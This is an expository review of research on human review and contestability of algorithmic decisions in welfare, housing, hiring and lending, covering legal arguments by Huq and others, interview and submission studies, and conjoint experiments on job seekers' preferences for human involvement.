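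A caseworker's goals can differ from the agency's, which complicates the argument from discretion. An agency might want to help people who have been out of work for years, while a caseworker wants to choose trainees who are likely to find jobs quickly. A job seeker benefits if she persuades the caseworker, but the caseworker might equally override a policy that would have helped her.

### Judgment by someone who could stand in the subject's place

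Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, argue that people in a democracy should be judged by someone who could be in their position. This reason for human judgment would hold even if machines became better judges. Their main example is the criminal jury. A juror who convicts a defendant knows that she could one day be on trial herself, so the judgment is part of how citizens govern themselves. A machine does not face that possibility, and they suggest that the legal system will not be ready for machine jurors until it has machine defendants.

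Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) replies in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges* that reversible roles matter because of what they achieve. Human judges may need to be exposed to the same treatment as everyone else, perhaps because this discourages cruelty and carelessness. AI judges might not need to share the defendant's vulnerability if they could achieve the same ends in another way. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson could answer that being judged by an equal is valuable in itself, but anyone who values it only for its effects will probably side with Ebrahimi Afrouzi.

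Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) argue in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* that reversible roles make mercy easier and that nobody can automate mercy, even in principle. In a benefits case, for example, an officer who has been short of money may recognise what losing a payment means and give the claimant the benefit of the doubt where the law allows it.

But the argument fits juries better than officials. Courts draw jurors from the public, whereas a permanent official with a secure salary may be very unlikely to claim income support. A bank employee could apply for a loan, but she knows the system from the inside. Role-reversibility also doesn't require the reviewer to hear from anyone. An officer who could easily be in the claimant's place might still decide from the file alone and never learn about the petrol money.

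### Huq's reply on participation and dignity

Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, accepts few of these arguments. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), he asks whether any of them justifies a general right to have a human decide. He considers decisions that governments make in large numbers and with enough past data, such as those on welfare and bail. He excludes decisions with an ethical component, which he thinks machines are unsuited to make, and so concedes a good deal to people who want a human to weigh mercy or hardship.

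Someone might want to take part in a decision for its own sake, but Huq finds little sign that the law protects personal participation as such. Although American criminal defendants have a right to represent themselves, most use a lawyer, so he argues that the law mainly protects the choice of a representative. He admits that current law is only a rough guide to what matters morally.

The usual argument from dignity is that a human decision-maker shows a person more respect than a machine does. Huq thinks the opposite may be true. A claimant might have to reveal her debts to a powerful stranger who has ten minutes for her case and may take a dislike to her, whereas a machine would not sneer at her. He suggests that an automated interface could reduce the stigma of claiming welfare, and mentions a therapy chatbot whose users found it easier to talk to because they did not feel judged.

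This is a good objection to the claim that human contact always respects people. It also fits the relational account, under which a contemptuous hearing should make people feel worse than a neutral one. But it doesn't show that people should have no access to a human. The claimant could apply through the automated system and ask for a person only if something went wrong. Huq replies that explaining a complex algorithm may require another machine rather than a human, and that wanting a human anyway may be a taste our children won't share.

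He also argues that mercy can't be the basis of a right, because officials grant it at their discretion and nobody is entitled to it. That seems correct, but a person could have a right to ask for mercy from someone able to show it without having a right to receive it.

### A better machine or a second look

Huq takes the instrumental argument more seriously. He discusses Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman whom the data scientist Cathy O'Neil describes in a book about harmful algorithms. An automated background check mistakenly failed Taylor, and she was refused housing assistance. The error was discovered only because a conscientious employee looked into the result. Her case seems to support giving everyone in her position access to such an employee.

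Huq worries about the other people who would use the same right, because those with money, education or confidence may be more likely to appeal than those with a good case. He calls the undeserving appellants "Elizabeth Taylors", and the reviewer has no easy way to tell false stories from true ones. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* makes the same point about school grades. The total number of wrong grades could rise if most complaints come from wealthy parents of students who deserved low marks and some of those complaints succeed.

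Review increases the total number of errors if the reviewer wrongly grants more claims than she rightly corrects. Suppose a program refuses 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly. Half of those 100 ask for a review, and the reviewer corrects 60% of their cases, which removes 30 errors. Another 200 people who were rightly refused also ask for a review. If the reviewer wrongly grants 10% of their claims, she adds 20 errors, so the total falls by 10. If she wrongly grants 20%, she adds 40, and the total rises by 10.

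More generally, review reduces the number of errors only if

W × a × c > R × b × f

where W and R are the numbers of wrong and right refusals, a and b are the shares of each group that ask for a review, c is the share of wrong refusals that the reviewer corrects, and f is the share of right refusals that she wrongly reverses. In the example, the overturn rate rises from 20% to 28% as the reviewer gets worse. A high overturn rate is therefore weak evidence of accurate review unless someone has checked which reversals were right.

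The inequality counts every error equally, which we may not want. Refusing someone who needs the money to eat is worse than making one payment too many. Huq replies that the payment could have gone to another needy person, and that wrongly releasing a dangerous defendant on bail could lead to a serious crime. A society could still give more weight to wrongful refusals, and it would then accept more false reversals for each correction.

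Huq's evidence that human review makes decisions worse comes mostly from criminal justice. Studies found that probation officers' changes to risk scores reduced accuracy. Huq also treats the federal sentencing guidelines as a simple algorithm and judges as its human reviewers. After the Supreme Court gave judges more freedom to depart from the guidelines in 2005, differences between judges' sentences grew sharply, and some studies also found larger racial disparities.

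These cases are less relevant to a review for someone like Taylor. Probation officers were predicting who would reoffend, which nobody could look up at the time, whereas an official can check whether two people with similar names are the same person. The sentencing studies measured differences between judges rather than errors, and Huq himself says that disparities alone don't prove an arrangement is flawed. Like Green's evidence, Huq's is a reason not to let officials second-guess predictions, but we can infer much less from it about a reviewer who receives a birth certificate.

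Huq has another argument that would apply even to good reviewers. The law often fixes in advance which facts matter, so a claimant's unexpected reasons may be legally irrelevant. If a benefit depends only on income, it doesn't matter that she is a devoted mother. But the agency can still have the relevant facts wrong. The petrol receipts concern income, and they show that the program has the wrong figure. Huq recognises that records can be flawed and that agencies may have financial incentives not to correct them, but he thinks the proper response is to improve the data and the program for everyone.

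He therefore proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which people could enforce in court. At a minimum, the program should not rely on flawed training data and should meet the industry's usual standards, though he leaves most of the details for later. In statistics, a program is calibrated if its probabilities match what happens, so that about 20% of the people it gives a 20% chance of default do default. Because calibration is a property of the whole group, a lender's score could be perfectly calibrated even if it used another man's debts to score our loan applicant.

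Huq would judge Taylor's classification by whether the system was flawed, not by whether it made a mistake in her case. He compares this to criminal trials, which we accept although they sometimes convict innocent people. But the comparison helps his opponents, since we tolerate the remaining errors partly because defendants get a hearing before they are convicted and can usually appeal afterwards.

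The right Huq proposes might also be hard for one person to use. Taylor could prove that she was not the woman in the record, but to prove that the system was badly calibrated she would need data on thousands of other people. A group of claimants or a regulator could do this more easily. Huq's systemic approach resembles Green's institutional oversight. Huq grants that individual review may help to diagnose faults in the system but doubts that agencies should spend scarce money on it. Whether they should depends on how much a review costs and how often it finds a real error.

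### Real and apparent human involvement

The arguments for a human reviewer assume that a human is really reviewing. Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser, in *Strange Loops*, ask whether it also matters if a human merely appears to be involved. They separate who actually makes the decision from who seems to make it, which gives four possibilities:

| | A human actually decides | A program actually decides |
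|---|---|---|
| **Seems human** | An officer studies the claim and refuses it | An officer signs whatever the program recommends |
| **Seems automated** | Hidden staff make decisions that arrive through an app | The program sends its own refusal |

The examples in the table are invented. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues are most concerned with the two cases in which appearance and reality differ. They call a false appearance of human judgment "skeuomorphic humanity", after designs that imitate an older object, as an electric candle does. The reverse is "faux automation", in which people do the work behind a system that appears automatic.

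People can respond badly when they are wrong about whether a person or a program is handling their case. A claimant who wrongly believes that an officer has already weighed her circumstances may see no point in explaining them again. One who believes that only a program will read her form may leave out her father's illness, which the employee who actually reads it would have taken into account. The public can also misjudge how much a government has automated, and voters can't sensibly regulate automation they don't know about.

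On the relational account, agencies may be particularly tempted to fake human involvement. If people feel respected because a human seems to have considered their case, an agency can create some of that feeling with a signature and a friendly letter, which would be human-washing. A claimant might then sincerely report that the process was fair even though nobody had considered what she said.

### Using humans only on appeal

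*How AI Can Learn From the Law* proposes letting an algorithm make the first decision and bringing in a human expert only if someone appeals. Experts could then spend most of their time on disputed cases, where they could apply moral, legal or clinical reasoning and consider information that the first decision left out because it is hard to quantify. Most of the article's examples come from medicine, including organ allocation, fertility care and hospital readmission.

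The proposal avoids one of Green's main worries, because the human no longer has to watch a stream of mostly correct outputs. It also gives the reviewer new information, such as the loan applicant's letter about his namesake.

Court appeals are an imperfect model for human review of algorithmic decisions. In a trial, the parties present their evidence to a human before anyone appeals, and the appeal court often concentrates on mistakes of law. If an algorithm makes the first decision, the appeal may be the first time a human listens to the person affected. An appeal as narrow as a typical court appeal would then leave out the information that is supposed to justify the human's role. The reviewer would need to consider the facts afresh, as Australia's Administrative Review Tribunal does.

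Organ allocation also shows that an appeal can affect people who aren't there. If a patient persuades a doctor to move him up the waiting list, someone else moves down without a chance to answer his arguments, and she may never find out that he appealed. Benefit claimants usually compete less directly, although Huq would point out that benefit budgets are limited too. As with any review on request, people who are too ill or too discouraged to appeal get only the algorithm's decision.

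### The person missing from oversight research

In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) criticises research on human oversight for concentrating on the professional who uses the algorithm. Researchers ask whether a judge, doctor or caseworker relies too much on an algorithm, and test designs that make the professional think harder. Ji thinks this work identifies a real problem but usually neglects whether the person affected can understand the decision, question it and change its course.

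Related work on "recourse" does begin with the affected person. It looks for changes she could make to get a different result, such as paying off a debt before she applies again. This assumes the decision was right about her. Telling our loan applicant to repay his namesake's debts doesn't help him, because he needs the bank to correct its record. Ji makes a different criticism, that recourse research takes the goal for granted, be it a loan, a job or a university place, without examining how people came to want it.

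Ji's main subject is how AI shapes people's ambitions and life choices, and his remarks on oversight come from a short philosophical survey of selected work. He does not measure how many studies include affected people. Still, he identifies a practical gap, because an experiment can show that a new screen design makes caseworkers reject more bad recommendations without including any claimants, letters or phone calls.

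## What affected people say in interviews, submissions and surveys

Some researchers do start with the affected people Ji finds missing, and ask what they would need to challenge a decision. The answers are good evidence of people's reasons and of needs that officials may have overlooked. But interviews with about twenty people can't show how common a view is, and no interview can show whether a review would have given anyone what they wanted. Many participants were also discussing an imagined decision or one about a stranger.

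### What a challenge requires

In 2019 the Australian government asked for comments on a draft AI ethics framework that included contestability as a principle. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, read the 116 published submissions and analysed the 65 that mentioned contesting, appeals, redress or related terms.

Only six of the 65 submissions came from individuals, and four came from community organisations. Another 23 came from academics, universities and research institutes, 19 from large organisations and smaller firms, ten from industry bodies, and three from government bodies. Many of these organisations are more likely to run reviews than to ask for them. Lyons and colleagues found no clear differences between sectors, but any differences would have been hard to find with so few individuals.

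The steps requested in the submissions were much the same as those Australian administrative law offers: notice, an explanation that gives grounds, a clear route to a review, and a new decision. None of the submissions described the route in detail, such as whether people would use an online form or write a letter. Such details can stop people from getting a review. Lyons and colleagues cite a survey by Myers West of 519 social media users, 230 of whom had appealed against a platform's decision. Many of the 230 had trouble, often because the platform didn't explain how to start an appeal or never replied.

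Most submissions proposed using the complaints processes, ombudsmen, tribunals and courts that already review human decisions. Several explicitly asked for a human reviewer. Two academics, Matthew Thomas and Katie Miller, wanted a right to human review even when a human had made the final decision with help from an AI system. Such a right would protect the loan applicant at the second bank, who lost his safeguards because an employee had looked at his file.

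Lyons and colleagues suspect that some respondents proposed these processes because they were familiar, and see some "humanity-fetishism" in the calls for human review. That is a little harsh, since people may trust a familiar appeal because it has worked. But few submissions considered whether procedures designed to catch human mistakes would also catch a program's. National Australia Bank did warn that a human who remade a decision could introduce bias and reach a result that nobody could reproduce. The research team's 2021 Pursuit article, *What is the law when AI makes the 'decisions'?*, adds that human review might be too much work for the available staff.

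### An explanation people can answer

In *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes for short stays, mostly in the Netherlands or Spain, and so could plausibly face a decision about illegal letting. The researchers asked them about a system that Amsterdam had designed, but not deployed by January 2024, to estimate whether a reported address was an illegal holiday rental. Each participant read a mock letter from their own city that accused them of illegal letting, mentioned a penalty of up to €21,750 and gave them six weeks to object by phone.

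Their answers amount to three requests: help in making sense of the decision, support in contesting it, and clear responsibility for mistakes.

Every participant first wanted to know why the system had flagged them, so that they could make sense of the letter. The researchers gave them an information sheet that listed the data behind the score and the weight of each item. The street code had the most weight, followed by whether the person who reported the address was anonymous. The sheet didn't satisfy the participants. One said, "Tell me the things I have actually missed." The weights explain how the program arrived at a probability, but a landlord can't tell from them which rule she is supposed to have broken, so she has no specific allegation to answer.

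Participants' next steps depended on their situation. A landlord with a licence could point to it, but someone who had never rented out the property would have to prove that they hadn't. Some participants wanted to challenge the program itself, but only in the second situation. Those who knew little about AI mostly didn't want to know how the system worked, because they couldn't see how they would use the information. People with experience of fairness in AI were more willing to question how the city had developed the system. A few participants said they wouldn't have read the information sheet outside the interview, so the study may overstate how often people would object to the system.

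*'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2018) also found that people wanted explanations they could use. In the study, 19 people in a small British city thought aloud about invented cases in which a computer had, for instance, refused someone a loan or frozen a bank account. One participant accepted a loan refusal because the explanation said that a higher income or a smaller loan would have changed the result. Another complained that a statistic about how many women had their accounts frozen gave "no information you can do anything with". In follow-up online studies with 325 and 65 people, the style of explanation affected judgments of fairness mainly when participants could compare several styles, which real applicants usually can't do because they get only one letter.

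Some organisations refuse to disclose how their algorithms work. Pursuit describes a case brought by seven Houston teachers and their union after a school district used an algorithm's performance scores to end the teachers' contracts. The company behind the algorithm said its workings were trade secrets, and the teachers argued that they could not meaningfully challenge a score they could not check.

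### Someone who can listen and change the result

The second request in the holiday-rental interviews was for support, starting with the reviewer. Participants generally preferred a human because they thought an AI reviewer couldn't change the result, while a human could answer unusual questions and deal with grey areas. These reasons are instrumental. Participants also wanted to feel understood by someone who listened actively, which is closer to the relational account. One contrasted this with a "nameless bureaucrat who doesn't really deal with my issue". The same people gave both kinds of reason, and we can't tell from interviews which mattered more to them.

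Participants in the British study raised similar objections, although no one had offered them a human reviewer. One said that with an automated system "there's no sense of negotiation". Another objected that a decision was "just simply reducing a human being to a percentage" and ignored the man's actual ability. A participant who read about an earlier borrower's unpaid loan pointed out that the borrower might have fallen terminally ill, which the data would not show. These participants wanted the decision-maker to consider whether someone was an exception.

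A program might be able to do this too. The participant who missed the negotiation also suggested asking applicants more questions or making the algorithm more complicated, and either change might give the program the information it lacked. Other participants accepted the use of statistics when they agreed with the conclusion. One understood why an insurer would charge a young man more, because young men have more accidents.

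A computer made the decision in every case Binns and colleagues studied, so their research can't show whether a human would have seemed fairer. A bank clerk who applied the same percentages might have annoyed people just as much. The researchers also left out a standard question about whether people had been able to express their views, partly because participants found it hard to apply to a computer. The ratings therefore don't measure voice, although the lack of it was one of the participants' complaints.

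### Help from other people

A few of the landlords in Yurrita and colleagues' interviews described contesting a decision as a fight, because the city would have more power and know more than they did. Many wanted an independent third party with legal and technical knowledge to ask questions for them. The landlords usually planned to resolve their own case first, but thought a challenge to the algorithm itself would work better if people brought it as a group. One landlord said they wouldn't start by attacking the system alone, but could form a consortium to discredit it if more people got the same letter.

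These participants all had university degrees and still expected to need help, so people with less education probably need more. Several Australian submissions raised this problem. The Gradient Institute, a research organisation, wrote that a right to contest is only an opportunity, and that people differ in the knowledge, resources and time they have to use it. Other submissions proposed class actions, publicly funded support, and letting lawyers or other groups bring a challenge on someone's behalf.

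Karusala, Upadhyay and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Contestability on the Margins*, studied people who had dealt with refusals. Near Chennai in India, they spoke to 20 land deed applicants from the Irula, an Indigenous community with high rates of poverty, as well as to officials and to staff of a non-governmental organisation (NGO) that helps the applicants. Around Boston, they interviewed six people who had sought or used housing assistance, along with case managers, lawyers and housing authority staff. No algorithm was involved in either place, but the researchers chose these settings because governments are developing algorithms for similar decisions.

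The Irula applicants lost wages when they travelled to government offices, and officials there might claim never to have received their papers. NGO coordinators learned to make officials sign and date a copy at each visit. Some women were afraid to speak to officials alone because they felt they couldn't speak "well or courageously". Residents of one village said that a local leader had pushed them down the list for housing because they hadn't supported him in an election. A legal right to a human reviewer would not have solved any of these problems, because the applicants were already dealing with people.

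In Boston, applicants generally had ten days to respond to a letter. One woman, an immigrant from El Salvador, was refused priority status and won her appeal with the help of a case manager, who seems to have supplied most of the argument. She still didn't understand why the authority had refused her, and said she wouldn't appeal again because she didn't want to bother anybody.

Lawyers there explained how they made an appeal more persuasive. Where a tenant on her own might apologise and promise that it won't happen again, a lawyer would tell the authority that she was in treatment for anxiety and depression and that her doctor would reassess her medication. Lawyers also coached clients to answer briefly and avoid outbursts. A hearing officer insisted that she decided on legal grounds, whatever the personal dynamics. She and the lawyers could both be right, because the lawyer may be presenting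 a legally relevant fact that the tenant didn't know to mention. Either way, the lawyers' accounts support Huq's worry that the people who win appeals may be those with the best help.

One woman who was losing her housing voucher wanted a voice and respect even though she expected no influence over the result. She accepted that she had no legal defence, but said that with an advocate she would at least have left with her "dignity" and "self worth".

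Karusala and colleagues may overstate how much helpers matter. Lawyers and case managers put the researchers in touch with applicants in Boston, and near Chennai the NGO arranged many of the meetings and one of its workers translated. People who had given up without finding help would have been harder to reach. The researchers also didn't compare appeals made with and without a helper. Still, the barriers they describe are specific enough for designers to act on. Schmude, Pahr and colleagues (2026), in *Humans-in-the-Contestability-Loop*, have since designed an interface to help social counsellors understand and contest the output of a welfare fraud detection system.

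### Whose job it is to find the mistake

The landlords' third request was about responsibility. They valued the right to contest a decision, but agreed that it wasn't their job to correct an AI system's mistakes. A few wanted compensation for the time they would lose. One said the city should answer for the system even if a contractor had built it, because a citizen has no way of knowing who did what.

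Another participant wanted employees to contest the AI's output before sending the letter. A third proposed a procedure for this, in which the city would contact the person before issuing any warning, give its reasons and discuss them. If the system had made a mistake, the reviewer would stop it from flagging that person again. This is built-in review with the decision subject taking part, which would avoid the main weakness of an employee checking a file alone. It would also be expensive, because someone would have to talk to everyone the system flagged. Yurrita and colleagues acknowledge that public agencies may lack the staff to meet the needs they identified.

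In a submission, the consulting firm KPMG likewise argued that the burden of contesting shouldn't fall only on victims, and that organisations should look for harm themselves. Lyons and colleagues illustrate the danger of relying on victims to contest decisions with robodebt, an Australian system that raised debts against benefit recipients by matching their payments with tax records. Recipients got letters pressing them to prove that they owed nothing, and many never contested their debts. A tribunal overturned some of the debts, but the government kept using the system until a class action forced it to concede that the system was unlawful.

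### What larger surveys add

*Assessing and Suing an Algorithm* (Treyger, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), a report for the research organisation RAND, surveyed a representative sample of 5,000 Americans. Each respondent read about a well-qualified applicant who didn't get a job, then about an eligible person whose claim for unemployment benefits was refused as potentially fraudulent. The researchers randomly varied whether humans or an AI algorithm had made each decision.

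| Decision | Called the process unfair when humans decided | Called the process unfair when AI decided |
|---|---|---|
| Rejecting a qualified job applicant | 23.4% | 65.3% |
| Wrongly refusing unemployment benefits | 41.5% | 70% |

The gap for benefits is somewhat inflated, because respondents who had already read about an AI hiring decision judged the benefits algorithm more harshly. Among those who had first read about human recruiters, the gap was still about 25 percentage points. Most people didn't call the human process unfair, even when it had clearly produced the wrong result. This fits Sunstein and Gaffe's suggestion that people forgive human mistakes more easily.

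Respondents were more likely to see the algorithms as inaccurate and opaque, but not consistently more likely to see them as biased. For hiring, nearly 80% agreed that the algorithm might not identify the best candidates, and nearly 60% said the same of human recruiters. The researchers asked about accuracy, transparency and bias when they explored the reasons, so respondents had little opportunity to mention negotiation or respect. The results are therefore weak evidence that people care more about accuracy than about being heard.

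Attitudes also vary with the type of decision. Treyger and colleagues cite a 2018 Pew Research Center survey in which 57% of Americans thought automated résumé screening was unfair and 66% thought automated analysis of video interviews was. Majorities also doubted the fairness of algorithms that scored people's finances or assessed the risk of people up for parole. In other studies, however, people rated algorithms as fairer than humans for university admissions, and Black respondents sometimes did so for law enforcement. People who expect an official to be prejudiced have less reason to want an official to decide. Survey results about hiring therefore can't be generalized to all automated decisions.

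The RAND survey is also about who makes the first decision. Neither scenario offered a human review afterwards, so the survey doesn't show whether respondents who disliked the algorithm would have accepted it with a good appeal. Respondents said they would be slightly more willing to take legal action over an algorithm's decision than a human's if the decision had been about them. Because the question was hypothetical, they could answer without having to miss a day's pay, find a lawyer or worry about how the official might treat them afterwards.

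## Choice experiments on which review process people prefer

Most Americans in the RAND survey thought it unfair for an algorithm to reject a qualified applicant, but nobody asked them what they would give up to have a human decide instead. A job seeker may want a person to read her application and still prefer a program if it makes fewer mistakes. In a choice experiment, researchers describe several processes, ask people which they would prefer, and work out how much each feature of a process affected the choice.

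### How a conjoint experiment works

In a conjoint experiment, the researchers break a process down into features and vary each feature at random. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, showed job seekers pairs of hiring systems and asked which one they would prefer to be evaluated by. One pair looked like this, with the wording slightly simplified:

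| Feature | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | AI alone | AI suggests, human decides |
| Qualified applicants wrongly rejected | About 10% | About 30% |
| Explanation | None | Meaningful explanation |
| Human evaluation from the start, on request | Available | Available |
| Human re-review after a rejection | Available | Available |
| Independent bias audit | Not available | Not available |

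A job seeker who picks System B accepts three times as many wrongful rejections to get a human decision and an explanation. We can't tell from her choice which of the two attracted her. Other pairs separate them by offering an explanation with a decision made by AI alone, and a human decision without an explanation. Because a computer sets each feature independently, systems with and without a human have about the same error rates, explanations and appeals on average. If people choose the systems with a human more often, the human's involvement must be the reason, unless the difference is due to chance.

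Job seekers chose systems in which AI decided alone 32.0% of the time and systems in which AI made suggestions to a human 60.4% of the time, a gap of about 28 percentage points. In a regression that takes all the features into account, changing a system from the first kind to the second raised the probability that people chose it by 28.7 percentage points, averaged over the other features as they varied in the experiment. By comparison, a yes-or-no feature that settled the choice whenever two systems differed on it would have an effect of 50 points.

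The average effect of a feature in a choice experiment combines how many people care about the feature with how much they care, so it does not measure the share of people who want a human reviewer. Suppose 60 out of 100 people slightly dislike appeals because they cause delays, but choose on that basis only when two systems are otherwise equal. The other 40 always choose the system with an appeal. The average effect of an appeal would be positive even though most people would rather not have one.

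The effects also give a rough prediction for a particular pair. System B gains 0.287 for the human and 0.128 for the explanation, and loses 0.285 for the extra errors, for a net gain of 0.130. If the effects add up, people would choose System B about 63% of the time.

### Preferences among reviews

In *What's the Appeal?* (2022), Henrietta Lyons and her co-authors ran a conjoint experiment in which people chose between ways of reviewing an algorithm's decision. The options differed in who the reviewer was, how the review worked and how long it took. People preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part, and a quick answer. According to Wang and colleagues, rejected borrowers in the experiment gave more weight to the type and speed of a review than to the reviewer's identity.

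That order makes sense for someone like our loan applicant. He needs a chance to explain that the debts are his namesake's, so he might well choose a program that could consider his explanation over a human who wouldn't ask for one. Laws that promise "human intervention" but not a hearing may therefore leave out the part people value more.

Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023), in *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review*, tried to explain why people want a human reviewer. They assume that decision subjects want a favourable result, and argue that control over the process improves their chances of getting one. People expect a human to be easier to influence than an algorithm, so a human reviewer seems to offer them more control.

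This theory is close to Thibaut and Walker's instrumental account, but it adds that people are drawn to review partly because the reviewer can be persuaded. On this theory, people want influence over the outcome, and may want it whether or not the original decision was wrong. An applicant with a weak case has as much reason to want a persuadable reviewer as one with a strong case, and perhaps more.

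The theory implies that people who generally like to be in control should especially want human review. Psychologists treat the desire for control as a personality trait, and usually measure it by asking people how well statements about taking charge and making their own decisions describe them. In their online study, Lyons and colleagues found that people with a greater desire for control over their lives preferred human review more strongly. They also found that people valued interacting with a reviewer because it let them influence the reviewer and make sure the reviewer understood them.

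The theory predicts the link with desire for control, but the link isn't strong evidence that perceived influence is the cause. Researchers can't assign personality traits at random, and people who like control may differ from others in many ways, such as how much they trust unfamiliar technology. A more direct test would vary how easy each reviewer is to influence. Researchers could offer people a choice between a program described as weighing new arguments and an official described as having to stick to the file. If people want influence, many should choose the program.

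The wish to be understood is also hard to classify. A claimant may want the officer to understand about the petrol money so that the officer subtracts it from her income, or because being misunderstood is humiliating. The landlords interviewed about Amsterdam's holiday-rental system gave both kinds of reasons.

### What job seekers chose

Wang and colleagues tried to separate these motives. They used Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, to recruit 1,919 Americans who were looking for work. Each person made eight choices between hiring systems. About three quarters said that AI had evaluated them before, so most had some experience to draw on. The researchers published their hypotheses and planned analysis before they examined the data, which makes it harder to pick out convenient results.

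| Change to the hiring system | Effect on the probability of choice |
|---|---|
| AI makes suggestions and a human decides, instead of AI alone | +0.287 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | +0.285 |
| AI screens first and a human decides among those who pass, instead of AI alone | +0.257 |
| Applicants can get a human re-review after a rejection (appeal) | +0.156 |
| Applicants can ask for a human evaluation from the start (opt-out) | +0.129 |
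| Applicants get a meaningful explanation | +0.128 |
| An independent body audits the system for bias | +0.068 |

Including a human in the decision affected job seekers' choices about as much as wrongly rejecting 20 fewer of every 100 qualified applicants. This compares averages, and the researchers warn against reading it as the rate at which job seekers would trade one for the other. It still shows that job seekers cared a great deal about having a human decide, even when they could see the error rate.

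The screen gave a single error rate for each system. Someone who read it literally would assume that the rate already included the human's effect, so a system with a 10% rate wrongly rejected 10% of qualified applicants even with the human involved. If everyone read it this way, none of the 0.287 would come from a belief that humans catch mistakes. We don't know how many people did, and some may have taken the rate to describe only the AI.

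The small difference between the two kinds of human involvement is the most surprising result. If AI screens applicants first, the human never sees the people it rejects and so can't help a good candidate among them. Yet job seekers had only a 0.030 preference for the system in which a human could see every application. That gap stayed about the same as the error rate rose, although a human who can see the rejected applications should be more useful when more of the rejections are mistakes.

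People may not have thought through what "AI screens applicants first, human decides" would mean for them, or they may have assumed they would pass the screening. Either way, they gave the employer almost full credit for a human who could not have helped them if the program had rejected them. Employers who want to appear to use human judgment without paying for it could take advantage of this. Under European law, the human stage would probably count for less, since a rejection at screening looks like a solely automated decision whatever happens to the applicants who pass.

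The bias audit came last, with less than half the weight that job seekers gave an appeal. They were choosing for themselves, and an audit gives a rejected applicant no way to contest the decision. The result suggests that a government would have trouble persuading applicants that audits were a fair replacement for appeals. It doesn't show that audits are less useful. An audit could protect thousands of applicants who would never appeal, and Green and Huq both favour checks on the whole system over individual review.

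### Whether more errors make an appeal more valuable

If people want an appeal because it corrects mistakes, they should want it more when a system makes more mistakes. An appeal that reversed half of all wrongful rejections would cut a 10% error rate to 5% and a 30% error rate to 15%. In the experiment, each percentage point off the error rate was worth about 0.014 to job seekers, so the appeal should be worth about 0.07 to them when the error rate is 10% and 0.21 when it is 30%.

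It was worth the same at both. Between the 10% and 30% error rates, the effect of an appeal changed by only 0.001.

A result like this can mean that a study was too small to detect a change, so Wang and colleagues used an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out a change big enough to matter. They decided beforehand that a change of less than 0.05 in either direction would be negligible. The 90% confidence interval for the appeal ran from −0.020 to 0.022, well inside that limit. Even at the top of the interval, the same arithmetic as above implies that people expect an appeal to correct fewer than 8% of wrongful rejections. The value of the opt-out, the explanation and the bias audit hardly rose either.

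The results may still be consistent with the idea that people want errors corrected. A job seeker might conclude that a company whose system rejects 30% of good candidates wouldn't run a decent appeal either, so she would expect more errors but a lower chance of getting one corrected. Or she might take the existence of an appeal as a sign that the company is careful and that its real error rate is lower than the stated one. Job seekers learned only that a re-review was available, not how often it succeeded, and the experiment can't rule out either explanation.

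Wang and colleagues also cite work by Nussberger and others in which people judged AI systems from the outside. The participants valued being able to understand an AI's decisions however accurate it was, but considered this less important when accuracy was high. This finding is closer to what the error-correction account predicts. Outsiders may think about what would make a system work well, while applicants also think about what they could do if it rejected them.

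The value of human involvement followed a different pattern:

| Wrongful rejections | Advantage of a system with a human over AI alone |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.285 |
| 20% | 0.289 |
| 30% | 0.239 |

People cared slightly less about having a human involved when the system made the most mistakes, whereas the error-correction account predicts that they would care more. The fall of 0.046 is too uncertain to count as negligible under the researchers' test, but it may not be real. People seldom chose a system with a 30% error rate, particularly if AI decided alone, which left less room for a difference between systems with and without a human. In a logit model, which allows for this, the fall was no longer statistically significant. The safest conclusion is that human involvement did not become more valuable as errors rose.

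*Worse Than Human?* (Bambauer and Risch, 2022) reports a similar incidental result from a survey experiment. When a human and an algorithm both had a low error rate, 60% of people chose the human, and when both had a high error rate, 64% did. If people wanted a human mainly to avoid mistakes, they would have no obvious reason to choose one over an equally accurate algorithm.

### Wanting to win is different from wanting accuracy

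The job seekers' choices may still be consistent with Lyons and colleagues, who explain the preference for human review by people's desire for a favourable result. The experiment tested whether an appeal becomes more valuable when more of the rejections are wrong, as it would for someone who wants errors corrected. An applicant who wants a favourable result has a reason to appeal even if her rejection was right, because she may hope to persuade the reviewer.

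Suppose 100 people apply for jobs, 40 of them are qualified, and the system rejects the other 60. With a 10% error rate, it also rejects 4 qualified people, for a total of 64 rejections. With a 30% error rate, it rejects 12 qualified people, for a total of 72. The number of wrongful rejections triples, but the number of people who would like another chance grows by only an eighth.

An applicant who doesn't know whether she is qualified, and who thinks she could persuade a reviewer equally well either way, should therefore value the appeal only about an eighth more. The appeal was worth 0.150 at the 10% error rate, so the increase would be about 0.019. The experiment could not reliably distinguish such a small increase from zero.

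The reconciliation works less well for people who are sure they are qualified. Their risk of being rejected by mistake rises from 10% to 30%, so even those who care only about their own success should want the appeal much more. In a real job market they may still expect to lose out, because there are more good candidates than jobs. But the screen mentioned only wrongful rejections, and many people think well of their own qualifications.

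The two studies are compatible, but the newer one doesn't confirm the older one's theory. The relational account also predicts that an appeal will keep its value, since being allowed to appeal shows respect however accurate the system is. Wang and colleagues didn't ask job seekers whether they expected to influence the reviewer. They could have tested whether job seekers wanted influence or respect by stating how often appeals succeeded. If appeals never changed anything, someone who wants influence should lose interest in them, while someone who wants respect might still value the hearing.

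An appeal was worth about 0.025 more to people when a human was already involved in the original decision than when AI decided alone. If people only wanted to reach a human at some point, the appeal should have mattered most when AI decided alone. The difference also disappeared in the logit model, so it is weak evidence, but there is no sign that having a human in the original decision made people less interested in appealing to another human. The opt-out was worth the same whether or not a human was involved, which is odd, since asking for a human evaluation should add less if a human decides anyway.

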